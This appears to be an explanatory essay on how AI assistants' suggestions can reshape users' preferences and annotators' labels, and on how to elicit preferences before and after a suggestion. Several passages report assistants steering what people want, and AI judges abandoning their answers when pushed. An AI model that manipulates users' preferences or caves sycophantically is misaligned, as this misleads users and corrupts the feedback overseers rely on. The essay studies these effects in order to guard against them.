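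Carroll and colleagues suggest that the standard way of training language models on human feedback resembles judging influence by what the person wants at the end, because people rate a response after it has affected them. They also show that the same numbers can describe harmful or welcome influence, depending on how they are interpreted. Ratings alone therefore can't show whether Ruth has learned something or an AI has steered her. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without having solved this problem.

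### Preferences over weeks of use

Most methods for training and evaluating language models assume that people's preferences stay the same, according to *Long-term Measurements* (2026). Recent studies have found changes within weeks, including in how people feel about AI. In *Tailored to you* (2026), participants felt closer to a chatbot and thought it more competent with each session. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports that effect from a three-week study of 12 sessions.

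Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a person or an AI, then randomly assigned them one or the other. Talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it again, even if they had originally wanted a person. In a 28-day study of 981 people, which the researchers ran with OpenAI, daily five-minute conversations shifted people's preferences from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal.

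People may have learned that AI was better at emotional support than they had expected. The researchers worry that each conversation with AI makes the next one with a human less likely. In either case, a company that measured demand for emotional support from AI would count some demand that its product had helped create.

Some changes in what users want have causes other than the AI. In *HorizonBench* (2026), 160 people who had a life event coming up rated six preferences connected with it, then rated them again a fortnight later. For 17.5 percent of the events, between two and five of the six ratings had shifted by three points or more on a seven-point scale. Retirement is a major planned life event, so Ruth might have changed her mind about the coast without any suggestion.

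### Annotators who use AI

The people whose judgments train and test AI systems may also see an AI's answer as they work. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara had 410 people label excerpts from community conversations, mainly about health and vaccination, with themes from a fixed list. Some worked unaided, and others saw a language model's suggested labels. Those who saw suggestions were no faster, but they felt more confident and often adopted the model's labels, which changed the distribution of labels. When the researchers used these labels to test the model, its measured performance rose.

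This measurement is circular because the researchers judged the model against labels it had helped to write. Some suggestions may still have improved the labels, for example by pointing out a theme that people had missed. A subjective task has no known right answer to check this against, but comparing the labels with those from people who worked unaided shows how much the suggestions changed them.

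Ordinary quality checks may not reveal such a change. When Wu reversed 10 percent of the labels used to train reward models, the models' accuracy at predicting people's choices fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Reversing labels on close calls did much more damage than reversing them on clear ones, and close calls are probably where a suggestion sways people most. Labels biased towards an AI's suggestions could be even harder to spot than random reversals, because they would be consistent with one another.

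Replacing the annotators with AI judges would not solve the problem. Most of the models Wu tested switched from their original choice in about nine cases out of ten when told that the other response was better and that they should reconsider.

### Asking before and after a suggestion

A developer could learn more about what Ruth wants by questioning her before and after the assistant makes suggestions. No one appears to have tested this full procedure, but existing experiments support parts of it.

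The assistant would first ask Ruth an open question about what she wants from retirement. She writes that she wants to stay near her grandchildren and stop work at 65. It then asks what she would want if money allowed, in case she left out something she thinks she can't afford. It also asks how sure she is of each answer. She is certain about her grandchildren but not about the date, and Strandberg and colleagues' results suggest that she would be less likely to notice if the assistant later got the date wrong. Asking these questions before making suggestions gives a point of comparison, as in experiments where reviewers judge a case before seeing the AI's answer.

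The software saves Ruth's exact words, because her memory of them may change along with her views. A summary by the assistant would be riskier, because people accept many false accounts of their own answers.

Next, the assistant suggests the flat on the coast and records the idea as its own. It should also offer an option that fits her first answer, such as a smaller house nearby. A label alone would probably not protect her from a one-sided suggestion, just as warnings did not protect users of biased autocomplete.

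The assistant then asks the user twice more what she wants, once immediately and once at least a week later, without showing her the first answer. In the first experiment by Strandberg and colleagues, people's opinions on questions where they had accepted a false answer shifted by about 24 points within minutes but only 13 after a week. A developer who asked only once, immediately after a suggestion, could mistake a temporary effect for a lasting preference.

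If Ruth now says she wants to live by the sea, the assistant shows her her earlier answer, the suggestion that followed it, and her new answer. Participants in Grassi and colleagues' study identified many swaps once they knew to look for them, so asking people directly may bring out doubts they would not volunteer. Seeing the change may not undo the suggestion's influence, but it gives Ruth a chance to object.

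Finally, the assistant asks Ruth whether she stands by the new answer. Asking "Why do you want to live by the sea?" would invite reasons for only that option, and some evidence, though not strong, suggests that giving reasons for a position makes people hold it more firmly. It would be better to ask for reasons for each option, and to make "neither" and "I'm not sure" easy to choose. Ruth might say that her grandchildren can stay for the whole summer, or that she had forgotten how much she wanted to see them every week.

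If Ruth still prefers the coast, the assistant should help her move there. Whether a wish with this history is fully her own depends on how the dispute about endorsement is resolved, but she is entitled to act on it. The developer should be more careful about using her answer to train the assistant for other people. Her answer shows what she wants after hearing the suggestion, and is much weaker evidence that people in her position wanted to move to the coast beforehand.

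### Users who have no view yet

Asking first works badly if Ruth has never thought about where to live. She may write down whatever comes to mind, and the software would then treat a guess as her original preference. The question itself can also shape what she wants. Wu cites a long line of psychological research holding that people often form preferences when asked, rather than recalling them from memory.

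For such users, *Beyond expert users* (2026) argues that AI agents should help people construct preferences as well as elicit them. *When and How to Ask* (2026) found that, in conversations about recommendations, users mostly preferred questions about general attributes at first, and questions about particular options once their preferences had become more concrete. The assistant could therefore ask Ruth how much she values being near family, having a garden or living somewhere quiet before it mentions any place. But its choice of attributes would still influence her, and the questions people prefer may not be the ones that best measure their wishes.

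The assistant should let Ruth answer "I don't know" and save that as her first answer. If she later chooses the coast, the record will show that the conversation helped form that wish rather than replacing an earlier one. Showing her several very different options in random order would at least keep the assistant from always favouring the same one.

Developers can also measure a suggestion's effect across many undecided users by randomly withholding it from some of them. Suppose 35 percent of users who receive the suggestion later say they want to live by the sea, compared with 20 percent of those who don't receive it. The suggestion has added 15 percentage points. If it discouraged nobody from wanting to live there, about 43 percent of the users who received it and said they want to live by the sea (15 ÷ 35) would not have said so without it. The developer still couldn't tell whether Ruth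 was one of them, or whether the move would suit her.
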